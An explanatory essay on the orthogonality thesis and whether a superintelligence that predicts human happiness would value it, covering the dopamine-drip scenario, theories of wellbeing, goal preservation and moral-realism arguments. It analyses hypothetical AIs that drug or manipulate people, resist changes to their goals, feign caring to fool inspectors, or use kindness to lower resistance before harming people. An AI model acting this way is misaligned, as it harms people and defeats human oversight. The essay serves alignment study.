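# Whether a superintelligence that understands people would care about their happiness, and whether AI should make people happy directly

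## The two questions and the terms they use

In a well-known thought experiment about artificial intelligence (AI), people build a very capable AI and tell it to make everyone happy. The AI works out that a steady supply of a pleasure drug would raise human happiness further, and more cheaply, than better jobs, health or companionship. It puts the whole population on the drug, even though it can predict that most people would object if asked.

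This case raises two questions. The first is whether an AI could predict human feelings better than any person does and still give human happiness no weight in its decisions. The second is whether an AI that does aim at human happiness should produce it directly, with drugs, brain changes or manipulation, or help people to live lives that they direct themselves. The questions are separate because only the first is about an AI that does not care about human happiness. The AI in the drug case pursues it above everything else.

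### From Williamson's robots to the dopamine drip

The idea is older than most research on AI. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, 1947), small black robots called humanoids arrive in a town under the slogan "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They offer their services for free and claim to have been "successful in eliminating human unhappiness" on other planets. One of them asks Underhill, who sells older robots, to sign over his property. He answers that he would rather run his own business and take care of himself, but the humanoid says that its Prime Directive, the rule in the slogan, makes this impossible. Another humanoid tells him that driving is too dangerous for humans.

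The bans spread from there. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay on the robots of Williamson and Isaac Asimov, notes that Underhill's wife may not cook, because kitchens contain sharp tools and hot surfaces, or read novels, because they are about unhappy people in dangerous situations, among other bans. When people find this protection frustrating, the humanoids operate on their brains to remove the impulse to rebel. Near the end of the story they operate on their own inventor, who comes back with no memory of his earlier life and says he is happy.

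The drug entered the discussion later, in 2012, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* article "Moral Machines" that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure "might consign us all to an intravenous dopamine drip". (Dopamine is a chemical messenger involved in the brain's reward system.) In a 2013 FAQ for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, Luke Muehlhauser described a variant in which a superintelligence rewires human brains so that people are happiest when they sit quietly in jars, since that may be easier than running a utopia for people as they are now.

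Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, quotes both passages to attack them, because he thinks the scenario contradicts itself. His paper matters here because it spells out how much the machine must know. He imagines the programmers telling the machine that the drip plan conflicts with their intentions and results from a design error. Loosemore argues that the scenario only works if the machine hears all this and replies "I don't care."

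### Predicting and wanting

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Stockfish, a chess program, already beats the best human players, but only at chess. A superintelligence would have that kind of lead in physics, in business, and in predicting how a friend will take bad news, because predicting feelings is also an intellectual task.

A mind's world model is the part that predicts what is true and what would follow from each possible action, including how people would feel. A host who knows that a guest is allergic to peanuts and leaves them out of the sauce is relying on a world model, as is a poisoner who knows about the allergy and adds them.

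The host and the poisoner have different final goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of opening car doors. People do this to get in and drive somewhere, and it would be odd to wish for a special delight in it. The drive may itself be a means, perhaps to see a sister, but eventually there is something the person wants for its own sake.

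The essay itself is about curiosity. Humans tend to enjoy finding things out and to value knowledge for its own sake. A different kind of mind could investigate the world just as thoroughly without enjoying it, by estimating how useful each new piece of information was likely to be. Similarly, an AI might study human joy and grief in great detail because the results helped it with something else. The general form of this idea is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

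### Three minds

Discussions of the drug case often fail to distinguish between three different AIs. All three may have the same excellent world model, but they differ in what they do with its predictions.

An indifferent mind is one that gives human happiness no weight. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* describes an AI whose only final goal is to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. If someone urged it to remake itself to pursue happiness instead, it would correctly simulate how happy it would be and predict that it would never want to change back. It would still decline, because it would also predict fewer cubes. The happiness in this example is the AI's own, but the same reasoning applies to human happiness. The AI would consider people's feelings only where they affected the number of cubes. According to the essay, this AI is an illustration, and real AIs are likely to have far messier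 goals.

The worry about an indifferent mind is that it would use up or destroy what people need while doing something else. It would have no reason to drug anyone for their own benefit. It might well be pleasant to people while it needed their cooperation, so pleasant behaviour is weak evidence about whether a mind is indifferent.

A happiness maximiser, by contrast, has the final goal of scoring high on some measure of human happiness, such as the level of pleasure in the brain, the number of smiles, or people's ratings of how they feel. Such a measurable stand-in for what is really wanted is called a proxy. Marcus's drip and Muehlhauser's jars both involve happiness maximisers. Williamson's humanoids roughly fit the definition too, though they guard safety as well as happiness, and the two do not always coincide.

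This mind cares whether people are happy. One contributor to *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a discussion of Loosemore's paper on the web forum LessWrong, says of Marcus's machine: "It has good intentions (it wants to make us happy)". Loosemore's "I don't care" therefore applies only to the programmers' objection as such. The machine he has in mind gives great weight to how they feel. Their distress would count because it lowers the score, but the drip removes distress along with everything else. The worry is that a happiness maximiser would succeed, leaving people happy by its measure but without most of what they had wanted. It would see resistance as another form of unhappiness to treat, much as the humanoids do.

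The remaining possibility is a mind that cares about what people value, such as finishing a novel, repairing a marriage, or bringing up children in a particular faith. If such a mind predicted that people would object to the drug, that alone would be a reason not to use it. But people value incompatible things and change their minds, and some make choices that will ruin them. The AI would have to decide whose values count and when, if ever, to override a person's choice for their own good, which philosophers call paternalism.

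The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one of these minds may do nothing for another. Teaching an AI more about human feelings would not make an indifferent mind kinder, and it would make a happiness maximiser better at maximising. Yet people often find it reassuring that a superintelligence would understand us so well. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* rejects the argument that a dull AI might fail to grasp the suffering of others, but a smart one would truly understand their pain and would then inevitably care.

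That argument depends on the word "empathy", which covers two abilities. Cognitive empathy is working out correctly what another person feels. A poker player uses it when he sees that an opponent is frightened and raises the bet. Affective empathy is being moved by what another person feels, as when a father winces at seeing his daughter trap her finger in a drawer. The two usually occur together in daily life, but a person can have either without the other. For example, someone may grow upset in a room full of upset people without knowing why they are upset. A superintelligence would have cognitive empathy almost by definition, because cognitive empathy consists of accurate prediction. Whether it would also have affective empathy is a separate question, and the reassuring argument depends on the unsupported assumption that it would.

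### What makes a life go well

An indifferent mind has no use for a theory of the good life, but much about the other two minds depends on one, including whether the drug would harm anybody. The usual term is wellbeing, which the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) defines as what is good for someone in itself. Wealth does not qualify because it is good only for what it can buy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* stresses the words "good for". The serenity of a Vermeer painting is a good thing, but it is not good for the painting. A person's wellbeing is how well their life goes for them.

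"Happiness" is harder to define. In ordinary speech it often means a passing feeling of contentment, while philosophers more often apply it to a whole life, and psychologists commonly measure it by asking people how satisfied they are. An AI told to make people happy would have to choose one of these meanings, and the drug is far better at producing passing contentment than at making a whole life happy.

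In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit sorted theories of wellbeing into three families. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a more detailed classification but describes Parfit's as the standard one.

Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure, and the absence of pain, makes a life go well for the person who lives it. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern defender, measured a pleasure mainly by how long it lasts and how intense it is. On that measure, a drug that keeps working and has no painful side effects gives people better lives than they have now, and those who object are misjudging their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Bentham's view also implies that the life of an oyster with some faint pleasure would, if it lasted long enough, be better than eighty fulfilling years as a human being. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid such results by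 ranking pleasures by quality as well as quantity, so that reading Shakespeare outranks any amount of basic animal pleasure. A follower of Mill could reject the drug because its pleasures are of the lower sort, though critics have long doubted that Mill's view is still hedonism.

Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. Merely feeling that one has written a great novel does not fulfil the desire to write one, so the pleasure drug looks bad for most people. But a drug can also change what people want. Parfit imagined one that is free, always available and highly addictive. It gives no pleasure, but it creates a strong desire for itself every morning, and going without it hurts. If more fulfilled desires always meant a better life, taking this drug would improve one's life by fulfilling a new desire each day. Desire theorists usually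 respond by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. That also rules out the pleasure drug for anyone who has such a desire, but an AI that could rewrite those desires too would bring the problem back. According to the encyclopedia, only desires a person actually has can count, so giving her a drug she does not want now fulfils no desire, even if she would want it if she knew all the facts.

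According to objective list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Typical lists include knowledge and friendship, and may include pleasure. If pleasure is on the list, the drug supplies a lot of one good but displaces the others, so it leaves people worse off on any list that gives the others much weight. Critics call these theories élitist because they seem to impose a view of what is good for people regardless of what those people think. Some defenders reply with a hybrid view, in which the goods on the list benefit a person only if she also enjoys or wants them. Others add autonomy, the informed and reflective living of one's own life, to the list, so that an AI that imposed the drug would take away one of the things that make a life go well.

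Deciding whether the drug is good for people doesn't settle whether an AI should hand it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications, so a person can hold a highly élitist view of the good life and also think that nobody may interfere with how others live. Likewise, a hedonist can believe that the drug would be the best thing for her neighbours and that no human or machine may force it on them.

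## How a mind can predict happiness without valuing it

An indifferent AI can know exactly how miserable a plan would make people and carry it out anyway. It uses its world model to predict what would happen under each plan it considers, scores each predicted outcome according to its final goal, and carries out the plan with the highest score. Its predictions include how people would feel, but whether those feelings affect its choice depends on the scoring.

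### Two plans for a city

Suppose an agent wants to make metal cubes and is deciding what to do about a city. Under plan A, it leaves the city alone and makes 100 cubes from scrap it finds elsewhere. Under plan B, it dismantles the city for its metal and makes 1,000. The agent's world model also correctly predicts the residents' average wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 10, which would be 7 under plan A and 0 under plan B.

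An agent that scores plans only on cubes gives plan A 100 points and plan B 1,000, so it picks B. A more detailed forecast would not help the residents, because plan B would still score 1,000 even if the agent learned the name of everyone who would lose a home and how each of them would grieve.

Now suppose that each point of average wellbeing adds *w* to the score. Plan A scores 100 + 7*w*, and plan B still scores 1,000 because its wellbeing is 0. Plan A scores higher only if *w* is greater than 900/7, or about 129.

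| Weight on wellbeing (*w*) | Score of plan A | Score of plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | B |
| 100 | 800 | 1,000 | B |
| 129 | 1,003 | 1,000 | A |
| 150 | 1,150 | 1,000 | A |

The agent with a weight of 100 does value human happiness. It would spare the city if plan B yielded only 700 cubes, but it doesn't value happiness enough to give up 1,000. A weight that protects the city now might also stop protecting it as the agent's abilities improve. If a better smelting process raised plan B's yield to 10,000 cubes and left plan A's unchanged, *w* would have to exceed 9,900/7, or about 1,414.

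Accurate forecasts matter once the weight on wellbeing is above zero. Suppose an agent has a weight of 150 but a crude world model. It wrongly predicts that the residents would settle elsewhere and end up with a wellbeing of 4. It therefore gives plan B 1,000 + 600 = 1,600 points, against 1,150 for plan A, and dismantles the city, a mistake that teaching it about people would prevent.

Plans have uncertain results, so an agent has to evaluate gambles as well as outcomes. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes the usual model. A utility function assigns a number to every possible final outcome, and the agent follows the strategy with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how probable each outcome is under that strategy. Tarsney notes that this is an assumption about how an agent pursues its goals and is compatible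 with any ranking of outcomes. He doubts the argument that enough optimisation turns every agent into an expected utility maximiser, so real AIs may fit the model only roughly.

The agent and the residents need not disagree about any fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, make a similar point in *Orthogonality*, a dialogue in the book's online supplement. The speakers are birds who feel deeply that a correct nest contains a prime number of stones. One of them says that "thirteen is correct" truly answers a question that birds are born to ask. An alien that steers towards something else is not disagreeing with them about thirteen. Likewise, the cube agent agrees with the residents that plan B would reduce their wellbeing to 0, so there is no mistaken belief for them to correct. (Whether it could also judge plan B to be morally wrong without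 being moved is a separate argument.)

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The example illustrates the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictures intelligence and final goals as the axes of a graph on which each point is a possible agent.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Some philosophers require more of a rational agent. Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pains, except those that fall on a Tuesday, which he doesn't care about at all. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, and his argument needs only that such a man might still plan brilliantly.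 So even if making cubes is a ridiculous goal, that is no objection to Bostrom's thesis.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky supports the claim by imagining an alien who credibly offers humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip people make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make many paperclips. They would want the paperclips only for the money, but an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could follow the same plan, because the plan doesn't depend on the motive.

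The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. For example, Bostrom says that a very unintelligent agent might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The words "in principle" matter more, because the thesis is about which combinations are logically possible. Bostrom warns in a footnote that this does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal, including one that respects humans.

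The orthogonality thesis doesn't establish which combinations of intelligence and goals are likely. AI developers don't choose goals at random, so the range of possible goals is a poor guide to the goals AIs will have. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, the same article as Yudkowsky's on another website, says that the thesis doesn't address whether a researcher would want to build an AI that makes paperclips or a nice one. The thesis contradicts only claims that some outcome is inevitable, such as the claim that an AI built to make paperclips would think about its goal, reject it as stupid and come to value all sapient life instead.

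Tarsney similarly reads the thesis as saying that training a very capable AI does not guarantee it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. He treats the claim that it is hard to give an AI the goals people want as a separate premise, and he thinks it is unclear whether that premise is true. Bostrom is more pessimistic. He thinks it is probably easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare. Yudkowsky and Soares go further, and argue that developers who race ahead are extremely unlikely to end up with the right kind of AI, because too few of the ways to perform well in training lead to a good future. Someone could accept the orthogonality thesis and still reject both of these predictions about engineering.

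The thesis therefore implies that an AI could understand human feelings perfectly and give them no weight. Estimating how likely people are to build such an AI requires evidence about how they train these systems.

### Why learning about happiness would not change the goal

Even if the cube agent understands how good happiness feels, it scores a change to its goal in the same way as any other plan. In plan H, the agent rewrites itself to pursue its own happiness and the residents'. Its world model correctly predicts that this will lead to great joy, no regrets and 20 cubes. The agent's current goal counts only the cubes, so plan H scores 20.

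The titanium-cube maximiser from the previous section turns down happiness for this reason. Yudkowsky and Soares also reverse the case by imagining an alien who offers a person a pill that would make her obsessed with tiny titanium cubes. After taking it, she would beg not to go back to caring about her own happiness, because that would mean fewer cubes. Hardly anyone would see this as a reason to take the pill.

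The same reasoning applies to almost any goal. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) traces it to a 2008 paper by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who argued that an efficient goal-directed system would try to protect its goal from changes, whatever the goal was. Nobody would have to program in this tendency, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to stop anyone from altering them. This applies only to final goals, so the cube agent would still switch from steel to titanium if titanium were cheaper.

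Bostrom lists several exceptions, though. An agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It might also drop part of a complicated goal to save storage space if that part would rarely make a difference. People sometimes knowingly change their goals too. For example, someone who does not much like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake.

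One exception arises when others can see an agent's goals. Suppose the city's residents could read the cube agent's goals and would supply metal only to an agent that valued them for their own sake. Adopting that value might then produce more cubes than any other plan. But this works only if the inspection is reliable, because an agent that could fool the inspectors would get the same metal by pretending, without the sacrifices that caring would require.

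Yudkowsky and Soares argue against another hope, that an AI would need humanlike feelings to think well. Their test case is curiosity. They oppose the argument that an AI without delight in discovery would miss important facts, so a clever AI would give itself that delight. An example in its favor is a person who might dig up a patch of odd-looking soil for no particular reason and find buried treasure. It seems that no calculation would have told her to dig.

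They answer that an AI could learn from such cases that odd details sometimes prove useful in ways nobody can foresee. It could adopt a policy of always investigating strange squawking in the bathroom, but checking discoloured soil only when that takes little effort. If it found too little of value this way, it could change the policy. Such a policy might even work better than curiosity, because human curiosity is far older than science and many students find the real explanation of lightning dull.

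The same argument applies to boredom. An AI that wanted only to eat tasty cheesecake might use a galaxy's resources to try every plausible recipe. Once further improvements became negligible, it would keep making the best cheesecake for the rest of time. It would know that a human would find this boring, but it would not regard that as a reason to stop.

An agent that chooses plans by expected score can learn from failure without suffering. If a plan scores worse than expected, the agent corrects its predictions, which changes its later plans. The chess engine Stockfish wins without any prospect of joy to motivate it. Even an AI that did want to feel good would have no obvious reason to make that feeling depend on people's happiness, and might instead maximize its own pleasure directly.

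All of this shows that a mind could be very capable without humanlike feelings, but not that actual AIs will lack them. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language models, which learn from large amounts of text, may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did.

### Feelings as a means to other ends

The cube agent would still use its knowledge of human feelings. Suppose the residents can fight back, and successful resistance would cut plan B's yield from 1,000 cubes to 50. If they succeed with probability *p*, plan B yields 1,000 − 950*p* cubes on average. That is less than plan A's 100 only if *p* exceeds 900/950, or about 95 per cent. As long as *p* is above that threshold, the agent will leave the residents alone, and they may mistake this for respect. To estimate *p*, the agent has to predict who would be angry or frightened, and which leaders the rest would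 follow.

It could also try to lower *p*. Suppose it uses 30 cubes' worth of metal to build a hospital, and the residents become so grateful and trusting that their chance of successful resistance falls to 10 per cent. Dismantling the city now yields 1,000 − 95 − 30 = 875 cubes on average. Until then the residents really are better off, and a visitor to the hospital might well conclude that the AI cares about its patients. But the agent built the hospital only to lower *p*, and would have used threats instead if they had lowered it as much with less metal.

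Bostrom says people might be able to arrange things so that an agent with an inhuman goal best achieves it by promoting human welfare. But he warns that the agent would change its behaviour at once if the situation changed and it expected to gain more by destroying humanity.

### Why later understanding does not repair the goal

Loosemore's complaint about the dopamine drip suggests a simple argument that AI must be safe. An AI that does not understand the instruction "be friendly" is too stupid to be dangerous, and one that does understand it only needs to be given the instruction.

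Rob Bensinger answered this argument in 2013 with the phrase "the genie knows, but doesn't care", meaning that a superintelligence can understand a wish perfectly and still act on some other goal. In his parable, a man asks a superintelligence to fulfil his values and finds himself in a heap of ashes. The man overlooks this possibility and concludes that the disaster is impossible. He reasons that a superintelligence would be smart enough to understand him and powerful enough to help, and that it would hate him only if someone had built the hatred in.

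Bensinger argues that an AI's understanding of people would come too late for programmers to rely on it by telling the AI to do whatever they really mean. The programmers write a goal into an early, limited system, when neither they nor the system can fully say what people value. By the time the system has improved enough to understand human values better than people do, it already has that goal, which determines what it does with its new understanding.

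In the city example, suppose the programmers meant to give wellbeing a weight of 150 and forgot. The agent eventually works out that they made this mistake and how horrified they will be when they discover it. Both beliefs are true and improve its world model, but plan B still scores 1,000 and plan A still scores 100.

The programmers could try to plan for this by adding an instruction such as "when you are clever enough to understand human values, adopt them", but they would have to write it in terms the early system could use. The instruction would need criteria for recognising the right values, and if those criteria were slightly off, the system would follow them and adopt the wrong values.

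*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, shows how a safeguard that seems sensible can fail. Its imaginary Outcome Pump resets time to steer events towards futures that score well on a function. The user has a regret button for emergencies, and any future in which he presses it scores terribly. In one scene, a burning beam falls on him as he reaches for the button. He never presses it, so that future scores very well. The pump understands nothing, unlike a superintelligence, but an agent that understood everything and had the same function as its goal would have no reason to prefer a different future.

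Bensinger also explains why an AI's understanding might improve while its goal stayed wrong. An agent that misjudges how the residents will react gets fewer cubes than it expected, and can learn from the error. But if its goal gives no weight to wellbeing, dismantling the city scores well by that goal, so the result doesn't prompt a similar correction.

Loosemore protested that he had never made the simple argument and that his point was about consistency. He found it absurd that a machine could outwit the whole human race yet think it can "make humans happy" by doing something that every human begs it not to do. If it reasons that badly about happiness, he argued, there is no reason to expect it to reason brilliantly about stopping people from switching it off. This is a fair objection to the idea of a machine that takes an English sentence as its goal and tries to follow what the sentence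 means. It does not apply to the cube agent, which has made no error about what anyone means. Whether it applies to a machine that aims at happiness depends on whether the machine's goal is the sentence itself or only a proxy for it.

Bensinger argued that programmers cannot leave it to the finished superintelligence to make itself care about what they intend. He did not rule out building an AI that cares from the start, and its later understanding would then be a great help, just as accurate forecasts helped the agent with a weight of 150. He was thinking of goals that programmers write by hand, so how far his argument applies to language models, which learn from human text and feedback, is a separate question.

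### Do intelligence and values develop together?

The argument so far has assumed that an agent's knowledge and values are separate. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) thinks they are not separate in any real intelligence. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, the taste is both a prediction that the berry may be poisonous and a judgement that it is bad. Vision likewise picks out dangers and opportunities and largely filters out the neutral background. In living things, knowledge and values evolved together because both served survival.

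Heylighen argues that AI needs the same combination because of the frame problem, the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms. No computer could score them all, so an intelligent system must ignore nearly everything. In his account, values determine what it ignores.

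Heylighen thinks an AI that judged every step only by its effect on paperclip production would be overwhelmed. To remove every obstacle, it would have to consider rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and how its remedies interact. Replacing wood with metal, for example, stops termites but encourages rust. Language models avoid this problem because they learn from human writing which next steps are plausible, and they absorb human values along with human knowledge. Such a model would not propose human flesh as a raw material if asked for a more efficient paperclip factory. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

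Heylighen is surely right that no agent can score every possible plan, but the cube agent compared only two. An agent needs shortcuts for finding promising plans, and shortcuts can serve any goal. Stockfish can't examine every possible chess game either, so it concentrates on lines that look likely to win, a standard of relevance that has nothing to do with human welfare. In the real world, too, what is relevant depends on what the agent is trying to do, though Heylighen would object that the real world is not a tidy, closed problem like chess. An agent making cubes has to take account of metal, electricity and angry residents, but it can study the residents closely without valuing them. The frame problem suggests that an intelligent agent needs some values, which is a much weaker claim than that it needs human ones.

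His evidence from evolution doesn't establish the stronger claim either. He says himself that natural selection promotes selfishness, and he connects the human instinct for dominance with wars, coups and poisonings. A courtier's knowledge and values evolved together, but he may understand a rival very well and still poison him.

Heylighen also argues that a mind obsessed with one goal would be too inflexible to be truly intelligent, since real minds balance many competing concerns. This is a good reason not to take the cubes literally, but an agent can have many concerns and still not care about human happiness. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants 200 different things, including an odd kind of symmetry and computer code that uses memory elegantly. If none of the 200 involves concern for people, the city is no safer than before. It makes little difference whether the agent adds its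 wants into a single score, as Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, or balances them case by case, as Heylighen thinks real minds do.

The objection is stronger as a claim about what is likely. Learning from human writing influences where a machine falls on Bostrom's graph, and the machine may well pick up some concern for people along with its knowledge of them. But Heylighen concedes that an AI trying to save its user from dismissal might dig up incriminating information about the user's boss and use it for blackmail, unless its developers train it to avoid such things. So an AI that learned from human texts may still find an unethical step plausible.

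He also warns against AI agents that could copy themselves whether or not they are useful to people. Selection among the copies could give them values that conflict with human ones, and they might, for example, compete with people for electricity. These agents could give human happiness no weight even though their intelligence and values had developed together, as he says they must.

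## Whether moral knowledge or empathy would make a superintelligence care

The cube agent can predict that dismantling the city would make its residents miserable. If it were intelligent enough, it might also work out that dismantling the city would be morally wrong. Some philosophers think that knowing this would stop it. Others expect empathy to stop it, because they think a mind that fully understood suffering would have to feel it and would then want to prevent it. If either group is right, an indifferent superintelligence is impossible, or at least unlikely.

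### From moral truth to motivation

The argument from moral knowledge has three premises. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls their combination the Moral Realism Tall Order.

1. Some moral claims are objectively true, whatever anyone thinks or wants. This is moral realism.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent can find out which moral claims are true.
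3. Anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is motivated to do it. This is motivational internalism.

If all three are true, a superintelligence would be motivated to do what is right.

Häggström is sceptical about the combination of premises, and one of his examples shows why the argument needs the third, internalism. Suppose the Ten Commandments were the true morality. Without internalism, a superintelligence that wanted only to win games of Go could work out that killing everyone would break the commandments and still not care about them.

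He also admits that the premises, if true, would defeat most of the usual case for expecting an indifferent AI. Replying that a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to change its goal doesn't help, because that assumes a superintelligence could have such a goal, which the three premises deny.

The premises have respectable support among metaethicists, who study what morality is and whether moral claims can be true. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which 65.35 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88 per cent towards anti-realism. They split more evenly on internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right feels some pull towards it, with 41.18 per cent in favour and 44.80 per cent preferring externalism, which denies this. If the two opinions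 were unrelated, about 27 per cent of metaethicists would hold both realism and internalism (0.6535 × 0.4118). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make the share smaller.

Internalism also guarantees only some motivation to act on a moral judgement, and many internalists accept that other motives can outweigh it. If the cube agent judged that dismantling the city was wrong, that might take 500 points off the plan's score of 1,000. The plan would still score 500, against 100 for leaving the city alone. Häggström's argument therefore needs a stronger version of the third premise, in which moral knowledge compels an agent to act on it. Many philosophers hold only a weaker version, which applies to people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

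Dung grants a strong, unconditional version of internalism for the sake of argument and still rejects the conclusion. He considers amoralists, people who understand morality very well but are unmoved by it. An amoralist might teach moral philosophy and give her friends excellent ethical advice, but feel no inclination to follow it herself. Internalists usually allow that such a person could exist, but deny that she sincerely judges anything to be wrong. On one account, she uses the word "wrong" only to mean what other people call wrong. So internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and doesn't predict what learning ethics will do to a mind.

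If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist should likewise conclude that it had not made a sincere moral judgement. Dung points out that this conclusion is not comforting.

A defender of the argument could answer that such a machine would not be a superintelligence, because it would have failed to grasp some truths. But a superintelligence only has to outperform humans at nearly every intellectual task, and this machine could still be better than any person at physics, military strategy and predicting grief. To be reassuring, the argument would have to show that a mind without sincere moral judgement must also be bad at some of those things.

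### Reflecting on goals

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that an AI capable of escaping human control could also reconsider its goals. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal, from general intelligence, which includes the ability to ask whether the goal is worth pursuing. A chess program has only the instrumental kind. An adult playing chess with a small child uses general intelligence when she realises that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and lets the child win. Müller and Cannon argue that an AI would need general intelligence to escape human control, because it would have to think about things outside the task it was given.

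Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a vastly improved Go program. People who worry about such a program assume that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", or plan to rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to assume that the program could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

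Häggström replies that being able to consider a thought is different from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it is too intelligent to believe this. It can also consider whether keeping promises is better than breaking them, but it needs a standard for "better". If the program's only standard is the number of games it wins, and a promise doesn't affect that number, then keeping the promise is no better or worse than breaking it. Müller and Cannon could say that there is also an objective standard, but they would then need the three premises again.

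Their own examples don't show anyone adopting a new final goal. The adult who loses on purpose already cared more about the child's enjoyment than about winning. They also compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to decide which goals matter as the battle changes. The general may choose to lose a battle, but she does it to win the war. An AI with general intelligence could reflect in this way at length and still keep the final goal it started with.

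Still, humans do sometimes think about what they want most and change their minds. Häggström thinks this is because people are unclear about their final goals, if they have any, so they try different ways of living until something feels right. For him, the closest human equivalent of a single-minded AI is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. Dung explains the difference by how AI systems get their goals. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, developers choose a reward and the system learns to collect as much of it as possible. Some video-game systems learned to move in circles indefinitely because this earned points, and becoming skilled did not change this goal. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn many complicated real-world tasks from just any reward.

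These replies work best for an AI with one clear goal. An AI with many half-formed aims, as humans have, might well give some of them up after reflection. But it would have to judge each aim by the others, so it would come to care about people only if some of its aims already favored doing so.

Häggström describes a picture he credits to Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI that revises its goals moves through the space of possible goals until it settles on one. It could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but only on the goal that the true morality prescribes if the three premises are right. There might also be a moderate number of goals it could settle on, some much better for humans than others. Developers would then have to start the AI close enough to a good one for it to settle there.

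### Moral learning and rationality

The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung quotes, makes a more modest claim about how minds develop. He suggests that the ability to respond to evidence and the ability to respond to ethically relevant features may share a root. If they do, an AI with high general intelligence would probably acquire both, and removing its ethical responsiveness would damage the rest of its thinking. Railton's hypothesis is compatible with the orthogonality thesis because he doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral, but if true, it would make an indifferent one much less likely.

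Whether this would help people depends on what "respond" means. A swindler who targets lonely widows responds to their loneliness by exploiting it. If Railton means that an intelligent system would notice such things, he is surely right, but the cube agent would notice them too. If he means that the system would care about them for the widow's sake, we need an explanation of why learning to notice them would also make it care. Dung argues that moral understanding, however good, does not supply this motive. Railton draws part of his evidence from the cognitive deficits of psychopaths.

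Immanuel Kant went further and held that more rational beings see what is right more clearly and are more strongly moved to do it. David Hume denied this. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* describes the disagreement in terms of desire. Hume's followers hold that desires are beyond rational criticism and that knowledge only helps an agent satisfy them. Kant's followers hold that some things are worth wanting and others are not, so the desires of rational beings will eventually converge. A commenter objects that this is poor history. Hume knew that facts can change desires, since someone who wants a drink because they think it is gin will stop wanting it on learning that it contains gasoline. But Hume's followers deny that facts alone could make the cube agent stop wanting cubes.

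*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a blog post by a moral realist, defends the Kantian side with Parfit's example of a man who does not care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. A fully rational person would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad pain is. The post argues that a mind far beyond any human genius would likewise see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. The writer thinks moral realism is about 85 per cent likely to be true and the orthogonality thesis about 50 per cent.

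Bostrom's thesis requires only skill at planning, not full rationality. The post replies that an AI that could take over the world would have to know calculus, and that a mind that can discover mathematical truths should be able to discover moral ones. But mistakes in mathematics would leave the cube agent with fewer cubes, while a lack of ethics would not. A commenter adds that different axioms can produce equally consistent systems, as happened when mathematicians dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, and an AI might reason flawlessly from moral axioms that no human would accept.

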